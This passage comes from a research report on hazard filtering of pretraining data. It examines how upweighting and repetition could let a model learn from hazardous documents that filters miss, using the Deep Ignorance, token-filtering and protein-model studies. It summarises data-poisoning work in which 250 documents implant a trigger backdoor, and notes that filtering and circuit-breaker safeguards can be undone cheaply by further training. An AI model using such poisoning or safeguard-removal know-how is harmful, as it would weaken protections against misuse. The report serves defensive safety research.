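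The theory describes an ideal learner, but Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, explain how ordinary training could produce the same pattern. When a small network trains on common material, it overwrites what it has just learned about a rare task, so it has to start learning the task again at the next exposure. A larger network can learn the common material well enough that further training on it changes little, so the network retains what it learned about the rare task.

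The researchers first tested this on simple artificial tasks. When they lengthened the gaps between exposures without changing the overall frequency, narrow networks lost the rare task and wide ones retained it. The researchers then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text with new tasks mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

### How upweighting could carry a subject across

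The thresholds of 30 or 40 percent come from fitting hundreds of thousands of biographies into small models. Few developers would give that much of a training run to one small corpus, but a source with fewer facts can have a much smaller share, because learning depends on how often each fact appears. In an experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, texts about invented entities made up only about 0.01 percent of a training run. The researchers adjusted how often these texts appeared until a 1.5-billion-parameter model was learning from them, and it ended up answering 25 percent of the questions correctly.

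Upweighting a source raises the frequency of everything in it. Suppose that a million scientific papers contain 10 billion tokens, and that 40 of the papers each state a particular fact once. Suppose also that a model learns facts that appear at least once in every 100 billion tokens, a threshold made up for this example.

| Length of run (tokens) | Share given to the papers | Passes over the papers | Frequency of the fact | Learned? |
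|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 0.1% | 1 | Once per 250 billion tokens | No |
| 100 trillion | 0.1% | 10 | Once per 250 billion tokens | No |
| 10 trillion | 1% | 10 | Once per 25 billion tokens | Yes |

Ten passes over the papers bring the fact above the threshold only if the developer achieves them by increasing the papers' share of the training data. A longer run with the same share also makes ten passes, but it dilutes them with ten times as much other text. With the measured exponent of 1.152, increasing a source's share tenfold helps a model learn its rare facts about as much as making the model seven times as large.

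The same reasoning applies to a whole subject if its facts appear at similar frequencies. A filter that removed 90 percent of the papers on a subject could push many of its facts below the threshold, and a tenfold increase in the corpus's share of the training data could bring them back above it.

A developer can also raise the frequency of facts without changing a source's share, by keeping fewer of its documents and repeating them more often. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues kept 56.25 percent of the biographies and gave them the same total share as the full set. The model learned about 40 percent of the original set, compared with almost none before. When they kept 62.5 percent, accuracy dropped back to nearly zero. A strict quality filter could have a similar effect on scientific papers if the remaining papers keep the same total share of the corpus.

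Facts also appear more frequently when the source states them more briefly. Gu and colleagues added short entries with a name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies. When the added entries amounted to 30 percent of the original text, the model learned 20 times as many facts. The fictional fact sheets produced poor results, but these short entries supplemented biographies that already came in about ten paraphrases. Short entries might work well if the training data also states the facts in ordinary prose.

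Repeating real papers will probably produce a less dramatic jump. Gu and colleagues note that facts in real sources vary in difficulty and frequency, so a model may pass the threshold for one fact long before another. Their biographies also appeared in varied wording, whereas a second pass over a paper repeats it exactly. More passes would therefore show the model a rare fact more often, but without the varied wording that helps it use the fact.

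### Why 250 documents is not a general threshold

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents could make a model produce gibberish when it saw a particular trigger phrase. This worked for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The result does not show that a few hundred documents can teach a model any fact or skill.

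In the example of a million scientific papers, the model processes the missed hazardous papers 1,000 times in total. This is more than the 250 documents that taught a model to respond to a trigger, but it does not mean the model must learn what the papers contain. Those 250 documents all taught the same simple association, and the test used the same trigger as the training text. Learning to respond to a trigger is closer to reciting a sentence about the Velmory festival than to planning a visit around it. A set of scientific papers contains many different facts, some of which may appear only once, and a model has to connect them to use them.

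The trigger phrase also had no other meaning for the model to learn, so the rest of the data did little to counteract the 250 documents. A scientific term can appear in thousands of other documents, which may help the model understand a paper or teach it something different. Because the 250 documents were all distinct, the result doesn't show whether 25 documents repeated ten times would have worked.

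The result also has different implications for longer training runs than the biography experiments do. Souly and colleagues trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of documents containing the trigger still determined whether it worked. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, models failed to learn the biographies even after thousands of exposures when the biographies made up too small a share of the training data. A likely reason is that one trigger takes up almost no model capacity, while the biographies had to compete with web text for it. If so, factual knowledge from a large set of papers should behave more like the biographies.

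*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that a fixed number of documents always has the same effect. It examines how corrupted training text affects a model's predictions on clean text. In the paper's pretraining runs, the damage roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the corrupted share of the data. The exponent a varied with model size and the length of training.

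To explain this, they analysed a simplified learner that estimates many separate quantities from data with occasional extreme values. The learner limits the influence of these extremes. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the learner has only a few clean examples of each quantity and 2 − 2/q when it has plenty, where a higher q means that extremes are rarer.

For q = 2, these formulas give an exponent of 0.5 when clean data is scarce and 1 when it is plentiful. Cutting the corrupted share to a hundredth of its original size would then reduce the damage to a tenth if clean data is scarce, but to a hundredth if it is plentiful. When the learner has few clean examples of a quantity, a single bad one can dominate the estimate.

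The exact results apply only to this simplified learner. They concern the overall quality of predictions, not whether a trigger works or a model learns a fact, and they involve corrupted data, whereas a missed scientific paper is usually accurate. But if the same principle holds for factual knowledge, a few missed papers could affect a model's knowledge of an obscure subject much more than its knowledge of one that the rest of the training data covers well.

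## Residual documents: what hazard filters miss and where it lies

If a few missed papers can teach a model about an obscure subject, developers need to know what kinds of text their hazard filters miss and how much. Published recall figures are a poor guide because recall is hard to measure.

### Four kinds of residue

The simplest kind of residue is a whole document that the filter misjudges. A paper might describe a dangerous subject in unusual vocabulary or score just below the cutoff. A better classifier or a stricter cutoff would catch such documents.

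Hazardous passages can also appear inside harmless documents. Suppose a 10,000-token review article has one hazardous paragraph of 200 tokens. A classifier that judges the whole article will probably keep it, since 98 percent of the text is harmless. But models can learn from short passages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

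Filters miss some documents because the classifier handles their form badly. A classifier trained on English scientific papers may not recognise the same content in another language, a lecture transcript or a set of exam questions. These documents could have a disproportionate effect, because models gain more usable knowledge from new explanations of a paper than from extra copies of it.

Some documents are hazardous only in combination. One paper might describe a material and another a process, and a model that learned both could connect them. A filter that reads one document at a time can't catch this hazard, even with perfect recall, because each document is harmless by itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites evidence that models can infer knowledge from information scattered across their training data, and lists as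 an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that filters approve.

### How the Deep Ignorance filters work

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of a hazard filter. The researchers tried to keep models from learning what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. WMDP-Bio's creators had also collected papers containing proxy knowledge and papers on general biology, which served as labelled examples for the filters.

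The first filter flags any document that contains at least two of the 6,178 terms on a word list. To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers.

The second filter is a classifier that runs only on the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 examples, including papers, rewritten versions of papers and web pages. It splits long documents into chunks and removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the cutoff. This should catch some hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents, but it also removes everything around them.

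They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and annealed them on a further 50 billion tokens. Half of the annealing text came from web pages, 23 percent from scientific papers and 7 percent from Wikipedia. Most of the rest was instructions and questions with answers. The table shows how much each filter removed.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
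|---|---|---|
| Strong: word list alone in both stages | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Weak: word list in pretraining, word list and classifier in annealing | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 4.96% (4.4 million) |

The weak filter removed a document if the classifier gave any chunk more than about a 1 percent probability of being hazardous (a cutoff of 0.0105). With a cutoff of 0.5, the same classifier removed only 2.02 percent of the annealing documents. About 2.6 million documents scored between the two cutoffs, and the number of residual documents depends heavily on how many of them are hazardous.

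### Why measured recall can overstate real recall

O'Brien and colleagues report that, on their broader test set, the word list alone has a recall of 98.21 percent and a precision of 44.02 percent. The appendix on the filters gives no precision or recall for the classifier.

The word list's recall is also weak evidence of how well it works on web pages. The researchers added web pages to the test set by taking documents that the word list had already flagged and having a language model label them as proxy or harmless. The set therefore contained no web pages that the word list had missed, so the list was certain to catch every proxy page in the test. The published percentages are consistent with this, as the following counts show.

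| Proxy documents in the test set | Total | Caught by the word list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 9,588 | 98.0% |
| Web pages | 1,027 | 1,027 | 100% |
| All | 10,809 | 10,615 | 98.2% |

Recall on the papers is more informative because the word list had not selected them. But they came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the list's terms. A language model had rewritten three quarters of the 9,782 as articles, lectures or exams, which added some variety but probably kept much of the technical vocabulary. The result shows that the list works on text similar to its source papers.

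Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous documents, of which 600 resemble the test papers and 400 are in other forms. If the filter catches 98 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, it removes 588 + 240 = 828 documents. Its real recall is about 83 percent, and it misses 172 documents instead of the 20 expected from the 98 percent recall on the test papers.

Precision on the test set doesn't carry over to a real corpus either. More than a third of the test documents contained proxy knowledge, but the share in ordinary web text is probably far smaller. If that share were 0.5 percent, and the word list caught 98 percent of those documents and flagged 8.42 percent of the corpus overall, only about 6 percent of the documents it removed would contain proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably remove many harmless documents. Even the weak filter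 removed an article about oil prices and another about a cancelled basketball tournament, both of which mentioned the COVID-19 pandemic.

Adding the classifier can lower recall but not raise it, because the classifier is run only on documents that the word list flags. If the list catches 98 percent of hazardous documents and the classifier confirms 95 percent of those, the pipeline's recall is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent. In this example, the classifier more than triples the residual documents, from 2 percent to about 7 percent of the hazardous total. In return, the developer keeps many more harmless documents.

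O'Brien and colleagues argue that their filter's recall must have been high enough because the filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio. They did not measure recall on the training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. The scores are good evidence that the documents the filter missed taught those models little of what the benchmark covers. They do not show how many of these documents remained, or what a larger model would learn from them after several passes. The filtered models trained for only slightly more than one epoch.

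### Strong and weak filtering during annealing

The choice of filter matters especially in the annealing stage, because developers often upweight scientific text then. O'Brien and colleagues gave each model two tests. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt listed all four options, and the researchers excluded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the completion test, they scored each option separately and counted the one with the highest length-adjusted probability as the model's answer. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

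| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier (weak) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

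The strong filter removed almost four million more annealing documents than the weak one but did not clearly reduce proxy knowledge further. It did better on the completion test and worse on multiple choice. Each test had only about 1,000 questions, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. Most of the additional documents were probably harmless, or at least taught the model little that the benchmark measures.

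To keep the amount of scientific text steady, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that the weak filter removed with others that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. Any hazardous documents that the classifier wrongly approved would be in this group. If the replacement was one for one, the group's share of the annealing documents rose from 4.4 percent to about 9.4 percent. The strong filter removed the whole group.

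This is some evidence that giving borderline documents more weight does not necessarily add much hazardous knowledge. But it is one comparison, and the group's weight only about doubled, while a developer might repeat a scientific source ten times. If the classifier made few mistakes, the group contained few missed hazardous documents to upweight.

All the filtered models still scored about 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Some of that margin could come from knowledge in residual documents or permitted biology texts, and some from skill at guessing. The models scored near chance on the completion test, where they can't compare options, which suggests that guessing plays a large part.

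O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the finished models directly on the proxy papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. A small number of residual documents is therefore unlikely to give a model of this size all the knowledge that the filter removed, though it could still teach the model particular facts.

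### Does scientific text contain more residue?

There is little direct evidence on which sources contain the most residual documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that most of the documents removed from the annealing data were scientific papers from Semantic Scholar or ordinary web pages. But those are the documents the filters caught, and a source with many removed documents could have many more that the filters missed, or almost none.

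For the two largest sources, the classifier agreed with most of the word list's decisions. It often disagreed on pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where most of the removed pages that O'Brien and colleagues examined looked harmless. The classifier's cutoff was so low that its agreement on scientific papers doesn't prove the word list was accurate. The comparison also leaves out documents that the word list never flagged.

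Scientific papers probably contain hazardous technical detail more often than web pages do, but a filter trained mainly on papers should catch a larger share of that detail in papers than in web pages. The table below shows how these effects could combine. The figures for papers come from the running example of a million papers, and those for web pages are invented.

| | Scientific papers | Web pages |
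|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 million | 100 million |
| Hazardous documents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| Residual documents | 100 | 600 |
| Residual documents per million | 100 | 6 |

In this example, the web contains six times as many residual documents, but a randomly chosen paper is about 17 times as likely to be residual as a randomly chosen web page. This density matters more than the total number when a developer decides which source to upweight. The filter would have to catch more than 99.4 percent of the hazardous papers to bring the density of residual documents among papers below that among web pages. Scientific text therefore probably has the higher density, but nobody has published the measurements that would confirm it.

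Document length also affects what a filter finds. The scientific documents in the Deep Ignorance annealing data averaged about 370 tokens, so many of them must have been abstracts. An abstract is less likely than a full paper to contain two listed terms, but it also has less room for technical detail. A developer who trains on full papers could get quite different results and would have more reason to worry about hazardous passages in papers on harmless subjects.

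### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Hazardous passages in otherwise harmless documents are a problem for any filter that keeps or removes whole documents. Rathi and Radford therefore tried filtering individual tokens. Their models were too small for a useful test of dangerous capabilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving related biology knowledge.

To label individual tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many features that researchers can try to interpret. They picked 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. To cover whole phrases, they then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the training data.

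The researchers applied the filter in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. For comparison, they trained other models on data from which a conventional classifier had removed whole medical documents.

The effect of filtering was measured as a compute slowdown, which is the compute a filtered model needs to reach a certain loss on medical text divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30, while token removal caused one of more than 7,000.

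The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, each on the optimal amount of text for its size. If that means 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any they trained, so the figure would depend on extrapolating the curve below the smallest model. The figure of 30 is well within the 870-fold range of compute.

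Even so, token filtering has a clear advantage. Across different cutoffs on models with 521 million parameters, it consistently did less damage to biology than document filtering did for the same damage to medicine. It also did more harm to the largest models' written answers to medical questions. Document filtering still brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, so how much knowledge seemed to remain depended on the test.

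The document classifier was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94 out of 1 on test documents. Much of what it left behind was presumably medical text in documents mainly about something else. If hazardous science is spread out in the same way, a developer could misclassify very few documents and still leave a lot of hazardous text in the corpus. But medicine comes up in everyday writing far more often than specialised hazardous knowledge, so the difference between the two methods could be smaller for a real hazard filter.

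### How much labelling errors cost

Rathi and Radford tested how accurate a filter needs to be by randomly flipping some of the token classifier's decisions, so that it kept some medical tokens it would have removed and removed some harmless ones it would have kept. The unaltered classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels 11 percent of the time. Flipping 5 percent of its decisions would raise the disagreement rate to about 15 percent.

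Small increases in a low error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases made little difference once the rate was high. These experiments used models with up to 521 million parameters.

Arithmetic helps explain this pattern. Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of medical tokens, and a researcher then flips 5 percent of its decisions. It now catches 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1 percent, so the missed text rises from 1 percent to 5.9 percent of the medical tokens, almost six times as much. For a filter that catches only 60 percent to begin with, the same change raises the missed text from 40 percent to 41 percent.

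Real filters tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as documents in one language or on one narrow subject, rather than making random mistakes. Random errors leave a few hazardous documents on every subject, while systematic errors could leave almost all the documents on one subject and almost none on the others. The average result might look better with systematic errors, but the model could learn that one subject more completely, which would make it more useful to someone with harmful intent.

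A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by choosing a cutoff that gives very high recall. Rathi and Radford found that filtering out more tokens gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, if the model was large enough. They explain that an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text but leaves some of the other text, which is enough for a large model to learn from. But aggressive filtering also made the models worse overall.

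Better labels are another option, though they may be hard to get for specialised hazards. Rathi and Radford tested whether a strong classifier could learn from the imperfect labels of a much weaker one. The token classifier became more accurate than the labels it learned from, but the document classifier did not. They also note that methods based on gradient masking, which are meant to confine unwanted knowledge to one part of the model, may be less affected by missed labels.

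### Whether larger models need better filters

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, document and token filtering both became more effective with scale, causing a greater slowdown in larger models. This could suggest that frontier developers have less reason to worry about residual documents. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

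These positions are compatible because the slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, so it can increase even if the filtered model's hazardous knowledge also grows. Suppose that, as developers build larger models, scores on a hazardous task rise from 60 to 90 for unfiltered models and from 30 to 55 for filtered ones. The filter's effect grows from 30 points to 35, but if a score of 50 is enough to help someone cause harm, only the smaller filtered model is safe.

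Experiments on proteins show this pattern. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then tested how well the models could predict the effects of mutations. They scored each model by the correlation between its predicted ranking of mutations and the measured ranking.

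Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The gap between them widened, but the filtered models still achieved 36 percent of the unfiltered models' gain (95 percent interval, 13 to 60 percent). For non-viral proteins, the figure was 99 percent.

Maiwald and colleagues identified the viral proteins using a public database rather than a classifier's judgment of each sequence. The filtered models must have learned most of what they knew about viral proteins from other proteins, much as a model could learn something hazardous from a combination of harmless documents. This suggests that some capability can remain even when a filter removes nearly everything with the relevant label. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that removed close relatives of the viral proteins.

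The filter's effect differed greatly between virus families. In the largest model with the standard viral filter, one family accounted for about 78 percent of the lost ability to predict viral sequences. A developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter worked equally well for every family.

Maiwald and colleagues also restored the lost performance by training the filtered models on the removed sequences. This training cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest. They estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. For models that anyone can download, residual documents may therefore matter less than access to the removed data, at least if the hazardous documents are easy to find elsewhere.

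Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn dangerous skills from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues cite a similar trend in language models with up to 5 billion, but frontier models are much larger. Larger models can also learn rarer facts, so filtering could leave a fact too rare for any model in these experiments to learn but frequent enough for a frontier model.

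The results on scale are encouraging for a developer deciding whether to filter at all, but much less reassuring for one who has to keep a model's hazardous knowledge below a fixed level. The recall needed to stay below that level probably rises as models grow. None of these studies varied how often a model saw the documents the filter missed.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Frontier developers say little about their hazard filters, as with their other filters. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, by what method or how they checked that it had worked. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues write that model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, still often omit how much data was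 removed and how much compute was used for filtering.

Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download. This contrasts with the results in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter might have missed too much or targeted too narrow a subject, or the models might have inferred the missing knowledge from other text. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without figures for the filter's recall and the amount it removed. Casper and colleagues note that filtering out whole scientific fields seems to produce more durable safeguards than filtering out narrow topics.

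Developers of biological models have been more specific about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Outsiders can define such categories using public databases, which is much harder for hazardous text.

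Researchers at some companies also publish experiments on filtering. Anthropic, where Rathi works, has published tests of a document filter for weapons-related knowledge. These studies show what a filter can achieve under test conditions, but not which documents a particular commercial model was trained on. To estimate that, an outsider would need the filter's recall on each source as well as the repetition count.

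## Does repetition amplify residual documents? The argument and its premises

Recall determines how many hazardous documents stay in a corpus, and the repetition count determines how often a model trains on each one. The worry about repetition comes from multiplying the two. For repetition to give a model dangerous knowledge that it would otherwise lack, five things have to be true:

1. The documents that the filter misses are in the sources that developers upweight.
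2. They repeat along with the rest of the source.
3. A model learns more from a rare document as the number of passes rises from one to about 20.
4. What the model learns is usable knowledge.
5. Nothing else in training cancels the gain.

### Counting exposures

Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 hazardous documents and a filter removes 98 percent of them, leaving 200. If the developer makes ten passes over the filtered corpus, the model trains on hazardous documents 2,000 times. A filter with 80 percent recall would leave 2,000 documents and produce the same number of exposures in a single pass. To keep exposures at 200 over ten passes, the filter would need 99.8 percent recall.

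This count treats the tenth exposure as equal to the first. By the effective-data formula, ten passes over a text are worth about 7.77 times as much new text, so the 200 documents would be worth about 1,554 new ones, which is about how many a filter with 84.5 percent recall would leave. With the lower constant that Lovelace and colleagues fitted, they would be worth about 1,270, which corresponds to 87 percent recall. Under the original formula, the 200 documents can't be worth more than 3,200 new ones, however many times the model trains on them. That limit corresponds to 68 percent recall.

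These figures are less precise than they look because the formula describes average loss. Most of what a model can learn from an ordinary passage also appears in many other passages, so by the second pass the model has already learned much of it elsewhere and the repeat adds less. The model can't learn a rare document's content elsewhere. After one exposure it may have retained almost nothing, and the next few exposures could add as much as the first or more. In Hubble's longer run, loss test results for passages from little-read books improved more per copy between four and 16 copies than between one and four. Biographies showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that no single discount for repetition fits all rare text.

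The formula also treats knowing a few documents well the same as knowing many slightly. Suppose each hazardous document describes a different procedure, and a model has to see a procedure five times to learn it. With 98 percent recall and ten passes, it learns 200 procedures. With 80 percent recall and one pass, it learns none, although the total number of exposures is the same. But if the danger lies in general familiarity with a subject, 2,000 different documents would probably teach the model more than 200 repeated ones.

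### Two baselines

Comparing ten filtered passes with one pass is misleading if the developer would have made ten passes anyway. The table gives the exposures for all four combinations.

| | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 98 percent recall | 200 | 2,000 |

The filter removes 98 percent of exposures in both columns, so repetition doesn't make it less effective in relative terms. But the absolute number of exposures that remain rises from 200 to 2,000. If a model needed 1,000 exposures to learn a subject at all, the filter would prevent it from learning the subject with one pass but not with ten.

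Learning without a sharp threshold can produce a similar result. Suppose a model learns a fraction 1 − e^(−n/k) of a subject after n exposures, where k is 1,000 for an easy subject and 100,000 for a hard one. The curve and both constants are invented, but they illustrate how much learning depends on the subject's difficulty.

| | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy subject, no filter | 100% | 100% |
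| Easy subject, 98 percent recall | 18% | 86% |
| Hard subject, no filter | 10% | 63% |
| Hard subject, 98 percent recall | 0.2% | 2% |

For the easy subject, the filter prevents 82 percentage points of learning with one pass but only 14 with ten. For the hard subject, it prevents about 9 points with one pass and 61 with ten. Repetition therefore makes the filter less useful if the documents it misses are enough to teach the subject, and more useful if they aren't. Larger models tend to learn from fewer exposures, so a subject that is hard for a small test model could be easy for a frontier model.

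### Whether the missed documents are in repeated sources

Developers upweight scientific text because it makes models better at science, which includes science close to dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their unfiltered model to score well on WMDP-Bio so that they could see the effect of filtering. They therefore gave scientific text a larger share of the annealing data than it had for OLMo 2, an open model.

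Their word list probably also flagged scientific papers more often than web pages. It flagged about 8.3 million of the 89 million annealing documents, which included 20.5 million web pages. If it flagged web pages at the same rate as in pretraining, 8.42 percent, about 1.7 million of the flagged documents were web pages. If all the other flagged documents were scientific papers, the list flagged about 21 percent of the papers, or 2.5 times the rate for web pages. The true figure for papers is somewhat lower, because some of the flagged documents came from smaller sources.

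However, these are the documents that the filter caught. Suppose papers are 2.5 times as likely as web pages to be hazardous, but the filter misses 2 percent of hazardous papers and 10 percent of hazardous web pages. A web page would then be twice as likely as a paper to be a residual document. Papers could actually be much more than 2.5 times as likely to be hazardous, though, since the word list flagged many harmless pages.

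Scientific corpora therefore probably have more than their share of residual documents, but this has not been established. The argument is much weaker for other sources that developers repeat. For example, a developer who upweights mathematics has little reason to expect many hazardous biology papers among the repeated documents.

Once a missed document is in an upweighted source, it will almost certainly repeat, because the developer doesn't know which documents to treat differently. Removing duplicates doesn't prevent this, because it leaves one copy of each document in the corpus, and a model trained for ten passes over the corpus still sees that copy ten times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate sequences before training to limit memorization. They also filtered out sexual content and personal data, and plan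 to add filters for other individual harms.

The main uncertainty is how many times the documents repeat, not whether they do, since a developer may repeat some documents in a source more than others.

### Whether more exposures teach the model more

In controlled experiments, models consistently memorize a passage better when they are trained on it more often. Wei and colleagues found that even a single copy of a benchmark question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks they inserted, at least for models trained on 100 billion tokens.

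The best objection comes from the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, in which a small model learned almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures because the biographies made up too small a share of the data. They also measured the training time a model with 70 million parameters needed to reach a given accuracy at different shares. At shares above 40 percent, training time was roughly inversely proportional to the share, so the model needed a similar number of exposures each time. At lower shares, training time rose much faster as the share fell. At a share of 25 percent, reaching 40 percent accuracy took more than 2.9 times as many steps as expected from a power law fitted to the higher shares.

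The threshold also appeared when models learned a simple skill. Gu and colleagues took a mathematical dataset and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line. They mixed this dataset with web text and tested models on new pairs of points. Accuracy again stayed low until the dataset's share of the mixture or the model's size passed a certain level.

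Experiments on image generators provide further evidence that the unsafe share of the training data can matter more than the number of passes. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 8 million captioned images, of which a classifier had labelled 96,000 as unsafe for showing such things as nudity, violence and weapons. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to elicit unsafe images, and used the same classifier to count the unsafe results.

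The model produced more unsafe output when copies of the 96,000 unsafe images were added to the training data. Every training run lasted 100,000 steps of 256 images, so the size of the dataset determines how many times the model was trained on each unsafe image.

| Unsafe share of training data | Exposures per unsafe image | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | About 3 | 20.6% |
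| 5% | About 13 | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | About 26 | 26.4% |

Eight times as many exposures raised the rate of unsafe outputs from about 4 percentage points above the 16.6 percent baseline to 9.8 points above it. The effect grew less than eightfold, but the same images clearly had more influence when they made up more of the data. Keeping each unsafe image once and discarding most of the safe ones, so that the unsafe share was again 9.6 percent, gave almost the same rate of unsafe outputs, 26.2 percent.

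Unlike adding copies, training longer at the same unsafe share barely changed unsafe outputs. Friedrich and colleagues kept the share at 0.6 percent and doubled the number of training steps, so the model saw each unsafe image twice as often. Unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent. Both comparisons are imperfect, because this was a single run and adding copies in the other experiment also changed the mix of unsafe categories.

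Extra exposures from upweighting therefore probably teach a model more about rare documents. The evidence is mixed for extra exposures that come only from a longer run, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents, not their share of the training data, determined whether a trigger phrase worked.

### Whether the knowledge is usable

The argument is weakest here when a document repeats word for word. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test in which a model completes a sentence by choosing between two options, into the training data as multiple-choice items. They later tested the model on the same questions in a fill-in format. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose, and it was lower than on questions the model had never seen.

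In another test, they inserted conversations in which each user had a particular set of interests and circumstances. After 64 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model could match a description to the right one of ten usernames up to 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by guessing, so it had learned something that the conversations only implied. When asked the reverse, which description fitted a username, it did little better than chance.

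Varied wording helps, though not in every case. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the same biographies. Given only a person's name, the larger model trained on many paraphrases supplied the missing details more accurately than the one trained on the same number of exact copies. But paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, did not help the model answer the original questions.

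A model might still be able to use a passage that it can only recite. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models abstracts of papers on proxy subjects and asked questions that the abstracts answered. The models did well, although they had not learned the answers in training. If a user could get a model to recite a hazardous passage, the text would be in the model's context, and the model could use it as the filtered models used the abstracts. The user would have to know how to prompt for the passage, and neither of the two studies tested whether a model can recite a passage and then use it this way.

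Training on one document ten times is more likely to teach a model to recite it than to give the model knowledge it can use. The argument that repetition amplifies residual documents is much stronger if the filter misses several documents that explain the same content differently and the developer repeats them all.

### Whether something else cancels the gain

Repeated documents could crowd each other out, since a model has limited capacity. The Hubble models showed no sign of this. Wei and colleagues trained three additional models, each with only one kind of inserted text. One model's insertions were biographies and conversations, for example, and another's were benchmark questions. Each model memorized its texts about as well as the model that had trained on all of them. But an upweighted scientific corpus could take up ten or a hundred times as much of a training run as the Hubble insertions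 did.

Dilution and forgetting are more serious objections, but neither helps much if the source keeps its share until the end of the run.

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining can also prevent a model from using what it has learned, but the effect may not last. Circuit breaking, one such safeguard, trains the model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful material. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made the safeguard ineffective.

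Whether the gain from repetition lasts depends on the training schedule. It is reasonable to assume that much of the gain survives pretraining if developers upweight the source during annealing, but safer to assume that little of it survives if they repeat the source only near the beginning.

### Four difficult cases

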